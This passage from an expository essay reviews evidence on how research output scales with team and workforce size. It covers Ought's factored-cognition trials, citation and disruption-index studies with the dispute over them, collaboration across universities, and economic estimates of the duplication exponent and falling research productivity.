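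Libratus also improved at night, when its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had it compute better responses to the bets that the professionals used most often and that it had handled only roughly. All four professionals finished behind Libratus, which won an average of nearly $15 per hand, with the larger compulsory bet set at $100. The professionals divided the work sensibly and communicated well, but they needed to learn faster than Libratus did.

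None of these contests resembles research very closely, because nature doesn't quickly adapt to experiments the way an opponent adapts to moves. The games are better evidence about strategy against a capable rival. Even in that case, governments and companies can win by having more money, people or allies, which the rules of chess don't allow.

### Solving problems in small pieces

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, had people try factored cognition, the idea behind HCH. In one pilot, programmers each worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes and then had to leave notes for a stranger who would take over. They could not come back to the puzzle.

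In 2020 Ought published a more controlled experiment on arguments about film reviews. Its staff wrote short arguments for true and false claims about what a reviewer had said. Each participant judged a single step of an argument, without seeing the review or the other steps. A group can reject a false claim without anyone reading the review if enough steps in the argument for it look implausible on their own.

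The method sometimes worked. Participants spotted implausible steps in arguments for false claims, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

In Steiner's terms, checking an argument this way is a conjunctive task, because the argument passes only if every step is approved. If each participant has an 85% chance of approving a valid step, a valid five-step argument would pass only 44% of the time. Having several people judge each step would help less if they disagreed because the step was ambiguous without its context, since adding people would not supply that context.

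Ought's participants had little training, so their difficulties don't prove that skilled people with years to develop good methods couldn't solve hard problems in pieces. But the experiment gives some idea of how much people rely on seeing the whole, because one person with the review could have settled most of the questions in minutes by reading a page or two.

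## Publication records: research output as teams grow

Experimenters can seldom keep a group together for more than a few hours, but scientists collaborate for years, and databases record who wrote tens of millions of their papers. *Team size matters* (2014) reports that in 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, predicted that scholarly publishing would "move steadily toward an infinity of authors per paper". In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and found that the average number of authors per paper in science and engineering had risen from 1.9 to 3.5 in 45 years. Expensive equipment can't be the only reason, because the share of mathematics papers with more than one author also rose, from 19% to 57%.

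Team papers are also cited more often than solo papers. In 1955 the average team paper in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper, and by 2000 it was 2.1 times as many. Excluding self-citations lowers the ratio by only 5% to 10%. In the 1950s solo authors were more likely than teams to write one of the most heavily cited papers, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

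### Output per paper and output per person

By 2000 the average team paper had roughly four authors (the figure of 3.5 includes solo papers) and received about twice as many citations as a solo paper, or about half as many per author. Per author, however, teams produced about 1.6 times as many papers that reached 1,000 citations. Neither ratio accounts for effort, because the same person may spend a year on a solo paper and a week on a joint one.

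Researchers have a reason to work in teams even when it lowers their combined output. Suppose a person working alone writes two papers a year, and four people working together write five. Output per person falls from 2 papers to 1.25, but each of the four can list five papers on a résumé instead of two.

Real research groups seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, Jonathon Cummings of Duke University and his colleagues studied 549 groups and found that larger ones produced more than smaller ones. But when groups mixed several disciplines, members of groups of 13 published 42% less each than members of groups of five, according to Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013). The larger group therefore had 160% more people but published only about 50% more. If those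 rates held after a reorganization, an institute with five groups of 13 could publish 72% more by splitting the same people into 13 groups of five.

Splitting large teams would suit an institute with a fixed staff and many worthwhile questions. A government that wants one particular cure should care more about the best result any team produces.

How soon a result arrives may also matter. In *Faster alone vs. further together*, Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.5 million papers responding to 25 crises, from Hurricane Katrina to the release of ChatGPT. They chose events that began suddenly and had new names so they could count the days between each event and the papers that mentioned it. Solo authors published about 100 days sooner than teams.

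Nearly all of that delay comes with the move from one author to a team of two to four. Teams of five to nine took only 12 days longer than the small teams, and the largest teams were slightly faster. If delay grew with the number of pairs who might need to talk, it should have kept rising with team size. Perhaps most of the delay comes from having to arrange a collaboration at all. Solo authors may also write more commentaries, which take less time than a study that collects data. Team size was a weak predictor of speed, ranking eleventh of the 13 that Coles and colleagues tried, far behind the effectiveness of the government in the lead author's country.

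The papers that took longer got more attention.

| Authors | Average citations per paper | Citations per author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 to 4 | 15.1 | 3.8 to 7.6 |
| 5 to 9 | 25.0 | 2.8 to 5.0 |

Citations rose roughly with the logarithm of team size, so going from 50 authors to 100 would add about as many citations as going from five to ten. The gain also varied a lot between crises, and team sizes that did best in research on COVID-19 did less well in research on the September 11 attacks.

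This slow growth resembles what a group gains by choosing the best of its members' ideas, but it could instead arise because a paper with ten authors has ten sets of colleagues who may notice it. Coles and colleagues also point out that the causation may run the other way, with good ideas attracting more people.

### The disruption index

A citation count doesn't show whether a paper opens a new line of research or refines an old one. The difference matters here because an organization that could only refine existing ideas would be a poor substitute for a superintelligence that could produce new ones.

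Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), tried to separate the two kinds of work with the *disruption index*, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had designed for patents. It looks at what later papers cite. If they cite the new paper and ignore the sources it built on, the new paper has perhaps replaced those sources. If they cite both, it has probably extended them. The index is

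D = (n_i − n_j)/(n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The result lies between −1 and 1.

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its sources, and 60 cite only the sources, then D is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. If the first two counts were swapped, D would be −0.2.

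Wu and colleagues give two examples from physics. A 1987 paper that introduced self-organized criticality scores 0.86, because most later researchers cite it without citing its predecessors. A 1995 paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s, scores −0.58, because people who cite it almost always cite Bose, Einstein or other predecessors too. Wolfgang Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for this work, so a negative score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant. On average, though, Nobel-winning papers rank among the 2% most disruptive.

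Wu and colleagues analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and found that disruption falls as teams grow. As team size rose from one to 50, the average disruption rank fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among solo papers, 8.6% ranked in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by ten authors. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines, and the main exceptions were engineering and computer science.

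Wu and colleagues compared each scientist's papers with that person's other papers, adjusting for year and field, and found that disruption fell as the same people moved into larger teams. This is a strong check on whether the decline arises because more original people prefer to work alone, but it doesn't control for differences between projects. A scientist may work out a speculative idea alone and hire a team once the plan is clear, and adjusting for a broad field such as biology wouldn't account for this.

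Solo authors and small teams also cited older and less popular work, and recognition came to them later. Larger teams built on recent successes and attracted attention quickly.

Small teams' advantage in producing disruptive work disappeared among papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from several major public funding agencies. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or researchers may write safe proposals because they expect reviewers to prefer them. Either way, an institution that wants disruptive work may have to change how it chooses projects as well as keep teams small.

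A drop of 70 percentiles may reflect only a small difference in D, because most papers have a D very close to zero and a tiny difference can move a paper a long way up or down the ranking. In Wu and colleagues' data, review articles have an average D of −0.0009 and the original research they review averages 0.0008. This difference of 0.0017, on a scale from −1 to 1, separates the 46th percentile from the 77th.

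### Longer reference lists

The disruption index also depends on how many references a paper contains. Suppose the paper above with a D of 0.2 had also cited a famous article that 900 other papers cite. The number of papers citing only its sources would rise from 60 to 960, and D would fall to 0.02, even though the discovery was the same.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) argues that growing reference lists have distorted comparisons of disruption scores over time and between teams. The average article in the journal *Nature* had seven references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Papers with more authors also tend to have longer reference lists, partly because more people want to cite their own earlier work.

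Petersen and colleagues used a natural experiment at the journal *PNAS*, which began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format in 2011. The journal treated both kinds of submission alike, and the articles had similar numbers of authors and citations, but the longer ones averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others. The longer articles had disruption scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

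They then analyzed 7.8 million articles, adjusting for the numbers of references and citations. The relation with team size reversed, but teams of 25 scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than teams of two, which is too small a difference to matter for most decisions about how to organize research.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the reversal but argued that it appeared because Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years after publication, and small teams often wait longer for recognition. When Lin and colleagues counted for ten years or more, larger teams again scored lower, even after the same adjustments. They got the same result when they compared five and twenty years of citations to a single set of 2005 papers, so differences between generations of papers can't explain it.

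Missing data also distort the score. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so n_j and n_k are zero and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports that 97% of the papers with a perfect score in one large database had no recorded references, although most of the original documents did contain some. Such gaps are more common in older records, so they could explain why a widely discussed 2023 paper found that science had become less disruptive over the decades. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the decline remains when papers without recorded references are excluded, and that 20% of the critics' sample consists of editorials, reviews and other items that aren't research.

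That argument is about change over time, but the same problem could favor small teams. Older papers have fewer authors, so errors in old records would raise small teams' scores in any comparison that mixed decades. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also found the pattern within separate periods. But editorials and comments tend to have short reference lists in every period, and if they also tend to have one author, they could make solo work look more disruptive than it is.

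Self-citation could bias the result against large teams, because people who cite their own new paper are likely to cite their older ones too. In Wu and colleagues' data, self-citations made up about 3% of citations to solo papers and about 30% of citations to papers with 50 or more authors. Removing all self-citations did not change the result.

### The dispute in October 2026

The strongest challenge so far is Huang and Xie (2026), *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They took 47 million papers with at least five references and randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until every team size had the same mix of long and short reference lists. Larger teams then scored higher on the original index. For papers published before 1990, this held whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit, so the slow recognition of small teams can't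 explain it.

Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure that calculates a paper's disruption separately against each of its references and then takes the average, so that a long reference list no longer lowers the score. By this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

The new measure was better than the original index at identifying the papers behind Nobel Prizes and five other kinds of recognition. Given one recognized paper and one other paper chosen at random, it ranked the recognized paper higher 94% to 98% of the time. The original index did so 26% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

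Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They returned to the paper on the Bose–Einstein condensate in sodium, which confirmed and extended a result that another group had just obtained with rubidium. In their data, the sodium paper scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new measure, as if it had displaced the earlier work. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 had positive scores on the new one.

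A heavily cited paper gets a high score almost automatically. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a new discovery and 100 cite one of its references. At most 100 papers can cite both, so at least 900 cite the discovery without that reference, and the discovery's score against that reference is at least 0.8. Most papers cite a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones largely determine the average.

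This weakens the test with Nobel Prizes, since prize-winning papers are famous and would score highly on any measure that favors fame. It also casts doubt on the result about team size, because larger teams get more citations and their higher scores may partly reflect that.

But the reply doesn't rebut Huang and Xie's other experiment, in which larger teams scored higher on the original index. Lin, Yang and Wu instead compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Teams were more likely than solo authors to be in the bottom 5% of the index, where papers build most strongly on their predecessors, and this was especially true of teams of ten or more. That supports half of the original claim, that large teams develop existing ideas, but it doesn't show that small teams are more likely to produce the most disruptive papers once reference lists are equal. The two sides also disagree about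 whether the index falls as reference lists grow, although this should be possible to check directly from the data.

The evidence from Nobel Prizes is also inconclusive. Huang and Xie found that prizewinning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same decade and domain, while Wu and colleagues found that small disruptive teams were overrepresented among the winners. Both findings could be right, because a few giant collaborations can greatly raise an average. Among 500 papers, one with 1,000 authors would raise the average by about two.

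So the claim that small teams are more disruptive does not hold in general. Whether they appear more or less disruptive than large teams depends on how long one counts citations, how one adjusts for references and which index one uses. This removes one reason to think that people become less original as their organization grows. Even if the 2019 result were right, it would be about the number of people who write a paper together, and an institution with 50,000 employees could still let most of them work in groups of three.

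### Working across universities

Large research projects often span several institutions, which seems to cause more trouble than mixing disciplines does. NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* summarizes a study of 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects with more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with fewer, but projects with more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant colleagues together in person helped only slightly.

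Cummings and Kiesler (2007) followed this up in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, which examined how researchers coordinated in 491 projects and outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Investigators did less of this when more universities were involved, and Cummings and Kiesler attributed the poorer outcomes to the reduced coordination, based on a statistical analysis.

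These projects apparently suffered because people coordinated too little, not because they spent too much time in meetings. This is more hopeful, since an institution can pay for project managers and travel, or put everybody in one place. But the evidence is only correlational. People may choose to involve many universities when the work is unusually difficult, and more coordination might not have rescued it.

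Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues (2022), in *Team formation and team performance*, examined 43 million papers and measured the share of new working relationships in each team. Small teams' papers got the most citations when the team combined new and established relationships, while large teams' citations kept rising with the share of new ones. A large institution might therefore benefit from moving people between projects, although the pattern could also arise because successful projects find it easier to recruit.

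### How large a department should be

Brooks used the number of pairs of people in a group to explain delay, but those pairs can also help the group. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, assume that each pair of colleagues who interact strengthens a group, because they help each other. The number of pairs per person grows with the group, so the average quality of the work rises linearly with group size. Past a certain size, people can't keep up with any more colleagues, so the group breaks into subgroups and quality rises more slowly.

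They tested this on the British government's 2008 assessment of university research, in which expert panels graded the work each university submitted in each subject. A "group" here means the researchers whose work a university submitted in one subject, so it is closer to a department than to a team with a common project. The turning point varied widely between subjects.

| Subject | Size beyond which quality rises more slowly |
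|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 4 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 13 |
| Biology | 21 |
| Physics | 25 |
| Chemistry | 36 |
| Medical sciences | 41 |

Berche and colleagues use the model to work out where a new researcher would contribute most. Suppose, for simplicity, that the quality per person in a group of N people is a + bN up to the turning point, T, and constant above it. Somebody who joins a group larger than T adds a + bT, one person's work at the highest quality. Somebody who joins a smaller group adds about a + bN and raises the quality of each of the N others by b, for a total of about a + 2bN. The newcomer adds more to the smaller group if N is more than half of T. A new physicist would therefore add more to a group of 20 than to a group of 60, but less to a group of five than to either.

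The direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Good departments attract money and applicants, so quality may produce size. Berche and colleagues reply that quality would then keep rising with size instead of leveling off. But quality could level off anyway if a successful department runs out of excellent people to hire. Expert panels may also think more highly of departments they have heard of.

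Studies have mostly found little relation between a department's size and the number of papers it publishes per person. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo review several of these studies in *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2012). In 180 Norwegian microbiology groups, articles per person did not depend on group size. The same was usually true in the institutes of two national research organizations in France and Italy. One analysis of American departments found that publications per person rose with size at a diminishing rate, but other researchers reanalyzed the same data and found no significant effect.

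Abramo and colleagues criticize these studies for combining fields that publish at different rates. Italian biochemists, for example, published more than twice as many papers per person as Italian plant scientists. A biochemistry institute that grew by adding plant scientists would appear to become less productive even if everyone worked as before.

If output per person is about the same in large and small departments, doubling the number of researchers roughly doubles the number of papers. That is much better than Brooks's experience with programmers, but a department is mostly a collection of separate projects, so this is evidence about total output, not about how well large groups solve single hard problems.

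For teams that do write papers together, Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, tried to separate the benefits of size from its costs. They used more than 14 million papers in 19 disciplines and fitted a formula for the total benefit to a team of g people:

R = α × g^β × e^(−γ(g − 1))

A larger β means that the benefits of collaboration grow faster, a larger γ means that coordination costs grow faster, and α sets the overall scale. When β is larger than γ, the benefit peaks at a team of β/γ people. In geology, β is 2.54 and γ is 0.58, so the peak is between four and five people. The peak is between five and six people in materials science and one person in philosophy.

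Zheng and Hou inferred these figures from how common each team size is, not from how well teams of each size perform. They assume that scientists choose the sizes that suit them best, so a popular size counts as a beneficial one. If grant rules or a custom of listing the head of the laboratory push up the number of authors, the increase counts as a benefit of collaboration. Zheng and Hou also find that coordination became easier between 1960 and 2020, probably because of better communication technology. That is plausible, but under their method it largely restates the fact that large teams became more common.

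The formula also fits physics badly. In the estimates from the data, the benefit peaks at around four authors, but the fitted β of about zero implies that it falls from the first added author onward.

### Projects that leave no papers

Nobody assigns scientists to teams at random. If a promising project attracts money that pays for more people, its papers will have many authors and many citations even if the extra people contributed little. If people instead form large teams only for problems too difficult for a small one, comparing teams by size will make large teams look worse than they are. Adjusting for field, year and author doesn't remove either bias, because databases don't record how promising or difficult a project looked when it began.

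Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of discovery. A widely used method can collect thousands of citations without revealing anything new about nature, while an important theorem may interest only a few dozen specialists. Editors also seem to judge large teams differently than readers do. In a study of 1.4 million papers, large teams often had more impact but struggled to get into the leading journals, according to the University of Surrey's *Bigger and more diverse isn't always better* (2023).

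A project that collapses usually leaves no paper to cite. Suppose every solo project is published but half of ten-person projects collapse first, and the ten-person projects that are published earn four times as many citations as solo ones. Published papers alone would show a fourfold advantage for the larger teams, although the average ten-person project, counting failures, earned only twice as many citations as a solo one, with ten times as many people. If projects collapse because their members can't coordinate, publication data will understate the coordination problems they are used to measure.

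Cummings and Kiesler's work on universities deserves extra weight, even though they studied hundreds of projects rather than millions of papers, because they started with funded projects and then examined the results. Their data therefore included projects that achieved little.

Most publication data also concern small groups. About 98% of the papers in Wu and colleagues' analysis had ten authors or fewer. Extending a trend from ten authors to an institute of 10,000 people would be a guess, because a team of ten can still meet in one room.

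## Economic data: what additional researchers add to progress

Economists compare the research spending of whole industries and countries with the progress that followed. This lets them study much larger expansions than a team's growth from one author to ten. In some of their data, research effort grew about twentyfold.

Economists usually measure progress by *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. If the same workers and machines produce 1% more than they did last year, economists treat knowledge as having grown by 1%. This measure includes practical improvements such as a better way to stack warehouse shelves, but leaves out discoveries that nobody uses, such as a theorem with no applications.

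### The idea production function

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for how research turns into progress, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of knowledge, S is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The *duplication exponent*, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the speedup is smaller, perhaps because two laboratories unknowingly run the same experiment or the new recruits are less able. The limit that Amdahl's law puts on shared work would also lower λ.

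The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find. If β is 3, the growth rate that the same researchers achieve falls to an eighth each time A doubles.

| λ | Speed of progress with ten times as many researchers | Time they need for a century's progress | Increase in researchers needed for ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
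| 1 | 10 times | 10 years | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 18 years | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 years | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 63 years | 100,000 times |

A "century's progress" means what the original number of researchers would achieve in a hundred years. The time saved doesn't depend on β, because each advance is equally hard for both groups and the larger group just reaches it sooner.

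Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence requires roughly a tenfold increase in speed. To achieve this by hiring, a field of 20,000 people would need to grow to 200,000 if λ is 1, two million if λ is 0.5, and two billion if λ is 0.2. These figures may be too low, because a growing field can spread out over more problems, while the standard concerns work on a single problem.

### Estimates of the duplication exponent

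A 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found an average λ of about 0.2, and Erdil and colleagues cite it as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns. The estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labor and lower in studies that covered only rich countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.56, many of them based on how the number of patents responds to research.

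The 0.2 figure may be too low for a long, planned expansion. Random errors in measuring research effort push estimates toward zero, and non-random errors can also lower them. Erdil and colleagues point out that if a change in the law led companies to file more patents without doing more research, a study using patents to measure research effort would find that extra effort achieved very little.

How quickly the workforce grows also matters. An institute that doubles its staff in a year has to hire whoever is available, and may well give several of them the same job. If it doubled over twenty years instead, it could train people and open new lines of work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) make this argument in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* to explain why they set λ to 1 and use 0.75 only as a check. They acknowledge that economists have no consensus on the value of λ, and that the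 economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, in case researchers benefit from having more colleagues to learn from.

Better measurements alone might not settle the question, because a low λ and a high β can produce the same history. When research effort and knowledge both grow at steady rates, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains, the formula implies that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

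Suppose research effort has grown steadily by 3% a year and productivity by 1%. Then λ must be a third of β, but they could be 1 and 3, or 0.2 and 0.6. If a government suddenly hired ten times as many researchers, progress would at first be ten times as fast with the first pair of values and 1.6 times as fast with the second. The government could not work out which to expect from the past steady growth alone.

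Abrupt changes in research effort would help to separate the two exponents, but the data are often too poor. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research effort fits the record of progress significantly better than a λ of zero, which would mean that researchers make no difference. More likely, economists are counting the wrong people. To study progress in computer chess, they could count those who work on the leading programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. Neither count would include the faster computers that programmers use for experiments, or the researchers in other fields who spent decades developing neural networks. The open-source chess program Stockfish improved abruptly when its developers adopted neural networks in 2020.

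The formula is also an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative in which ideas never get harder to find, but the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the number of researchers. If researchers are counted individually, increasing their number from 10 million to 100 million would speed up progress by only 14%.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by research effort. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year. They report that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of the industry's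 research they count.

As the OECD explains, Bloom and colleagues take all spending on research, including equipment, and work out how many researchers it could have paid for, rather than counting actual researchers.

The pattern in agriculture is similar. According to the economist Matt Clancy's summary of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", research on raising corn and soybean yields grew at least sixfold, but yields didn't rise any faster. For seed yields in general, the paper's 2017 version estimates that research productivity fell about 5% a year, enough to halve it every 14 years. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

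Progress can be rapid even when the ratio is falling. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled more than 21 times, so if λ is 1, each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. In the whole economy, where Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3, each doubling of productivity needs eight times the effort of the one before. How much an institution gains from extra researchers therefore depends heavily on which field it puts them in.

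### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from economic growth. If regulations or weak competition kept good ideas from reaching customers, research productivity would appear to fall even if researchers had as many ideas as ever. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to measure ideas separately from growth, using data on American companies from 1977 to 2021. They used patents to measure ideas and found that the number of patents per dollar of research had gone up, as had the number of heavily cited and breakthrough patents per dollar. Companies with more new patents also grew faster, and this relationship did not weaken over time. The part of companies' growth that their patents couldn't account for declined.

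Fort and colleagues also estimated how much a company's patents increase when it spends more on research. Doubling research spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s, a clear improvement but still far less than double. Companies with more than 10,000 workers produced about 70% of breakthrough patents at both the beginning and the end of the period, so by this measure very large organizations have kept their share of the most original inventions.

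Patents cover only some ideas; general relativity, for example, could not be patented. Fort and colleagues concede that other kinds of ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses the productivity of manufacturing companies instead of patents. It finds that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s, but also that innovations go out of date sooner because rivals replace them. Some of each company's gain is therefore another company's loss.

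Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* concludes from work of this kind that the bottleneck is in markets, not laboratories. If so, an institution that aims to make discoveries could succeed even if companies were slow to use them. But this doesn't explain the figures for chips and crops, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress there by counting transistors and bushels, which don't depend on how well markets work. Those figures have a different weakness, which is that they track only one goal in each field. For example, some chip designers have turned from speed to saving energy, and a count of transistors would miss part of what they achieved.

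### The burden of knowledge

Research might also have become less productive because researchers have more to learn. Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has to study for longer or specialize more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can do. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of their research career, and narrower specialists need more collaborators.

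Suppose an invention draws on four subjects and a person has time to learn two of them. Two people can make the invention together. If each subject doubles in size, a person has time to learn only one, so the same invention needs four people, and the number of pairs who may have to talk rises from one to six. If the subjects double again, it needs eight people, who form 28 pairs. The organization has more coordinating to do because there is more to know, even though it is no worse at coordinating.

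In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) derived six predictions from this idea and found that data on individual inventors agreed with all of them. For instance, inventors have been getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams. The same idea could help explain why scientific papers have so many more authors than they did in the 1950s.

In the idea production function, the burden of knowledge counts toward β rather than λ because it grows with A. So some of what economists describe as ideas getting harder to find is a coordination cost. A single mind that could learn all four subjects would avoid this cost, and its advantage over a human team would grow as knowledge grew.

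But the burden probably grows more slowly than knowledge. People find shorter explanations and discard methods that no longer matter, and an engineer can use a transistor without knowing how to make one. Better textbooks and training would therefore help human institutions in a way that hiring more people doesn't.

### Attention in large fields

Researchers also have to notice one another's ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) used citation records to study what happens as the number of papers in a field grows. They found that in large fields, attention stays fixed on papers that are already well known. New papers are less likely to disrupt earlier work and seldom become highly cited, and the few that do become highly cited don't get there by gradually gathering attention.

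A rough calculation suggests how this could happen. If everybody reads 200 new papers a year, chosen at random, then two colleagues in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year have a 4% chance of both having read a particular new paper. In a field that publishes 100,000, the chance is four in a million. The paper may have just as many readers in the larger field, because more people work there, but those readers will rarely meet one another. They will have to pick an older paper if they want to discuss one that everyone knows.

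If Chu and Evans are right, doubling the size of a field could double the number of papers without helping new ideas spread much. But some of their evidence comes from citation measures of disruption, which have the problems raised in the dispute over team size. Researchers may also cite famous papers largely out of courtesy, in which case the list of most-cited papers could stay the same while the field took up new ideas.

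Age is another possible explanation. A young field may try many approaches until it settles on a productive one, and then grow because that approach works. Chu and Evans say in their supplement that they can't rule this out. If size is the real problem, an institution might be able to reduce it, for example by dividing a large field into smaller communities whose members read one another's work closely. Chu and Evans suggest changing how researchers share their work and what they receive credit for.

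### Too many researchers, or too few easy discoveries

Research may also have become less productive because people made the easy discoveries first. This would count toward β, while duplicated work and crowding would mostly count toward λ. How much of the decline each explains depends on the assumed value of λ. If λ is 1, the whole 41-fold fall in American research productivity since the 1930s comes from ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.2, the 23-fold increase in research effort was worth only a 1.9-fold increase, and ideas need only have become about 3.3 times harder to find.

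The two explanations, crowding and the exhaustion of easy discoveries, could be told apart if a field suddenly shrank. If crowding were the problem, the remaining researchers would become more productive. With a λ of 0.5, halving the number of researchers would raise output per person by 41%. If the easy discoveries were gone, output per person would stay as low as before. A funding agency could also test this by greatly increasing funding for randomly chosen fields and comparing them with the rest. Crowding would reduce output per person almost immediately, while exhaustion would reduce it only as discoveries accumulated.

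Neither explanation accounts for changes in researchers' average ability. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the share of the American workforce in research has tripled since 1960, while the average ability of researchers has fallen by 49%. On these figures, the total ability devoted to research, relative to the size of the workforce, has risen by only about half.

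Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings, using a model of who goes to college and who goes into research. Their 2026 appendix adds more direct evidence. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew about 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Scientists and engineers in a younger generation also had lower test scores than those in an older one, while other workers' scores did not fall. In Denmark, the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped after the government expanded enrollment in 2002. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the decline among inventors, since people with more to learn take longer to become productive.

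Bloom and colleagues tried to adjust for differences in talent by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates, but this only partly works if the average graduate has also become less able. The average ability of researchers should stop falling once the share of people in research stops rising. When Ekerdt and Wu treat this part of the decline in research productivity as temporary, the long-run growth rate that standard models predict nearly doubles.

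### How many researchers there could be

The world has roughly ten million researchers, a little more than one person in a thousand. If one person in a hundred did research, close to the share in South Korea, there would be about eight times as many. That would make progress 4.8 times as fast if λ is 0.75, 2.8 times as fast if it is 0.5, and 1.5 times as fast if it is 0.2. If λ is 0.2, progress would be less than four times as fast even if everyone on Earth became a researcher.

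Adding researchers need not lower their average ability if the new ones are talented people who never had the chance before. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Charles Jones on how many such people the world has missed because China and India were poor and women faced barriers to becoming inventors. But this source of growth runs out once everyone with the talent has the opportunity. The page also highlights Jones's accounting exercise, in which temporary sources of this kind, such as rising education, contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American incomes since the 1950s.

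After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, and the population may shrink. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, but a stable population requires slightly more than two. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) calculates what would happen if the population fell by 1% a year. He assumes that everyone contributes to new ideas, that productivity starts out growing by 1% a year, and that ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated. Income per person then levels off at 60% to 90% above today's, and knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level.

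Progress stops in this model because the amount of research that people will ever do is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all their future work adds up to what today's researchers would do in a hundred years. With a λ of 1, any discovery that needs more work than that would never happen, so a limit on the rate of progress becomes a limit on how far it can go. Increasing the share of people in research eightfold would raise the total to 800 years' worth but wouldn't make it infinite. Jones finds that if the population merely stopped growing, living standards would keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly.

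## Case histories: large scientific and mathematical projects

Histories of individual projects sometimes show who had the ideas, whereas national statistics show only how many researchers there were. The useful questions about each project are how many people had the founding idea, what work they could then divide among everyone else, and how the parts were coordinated.

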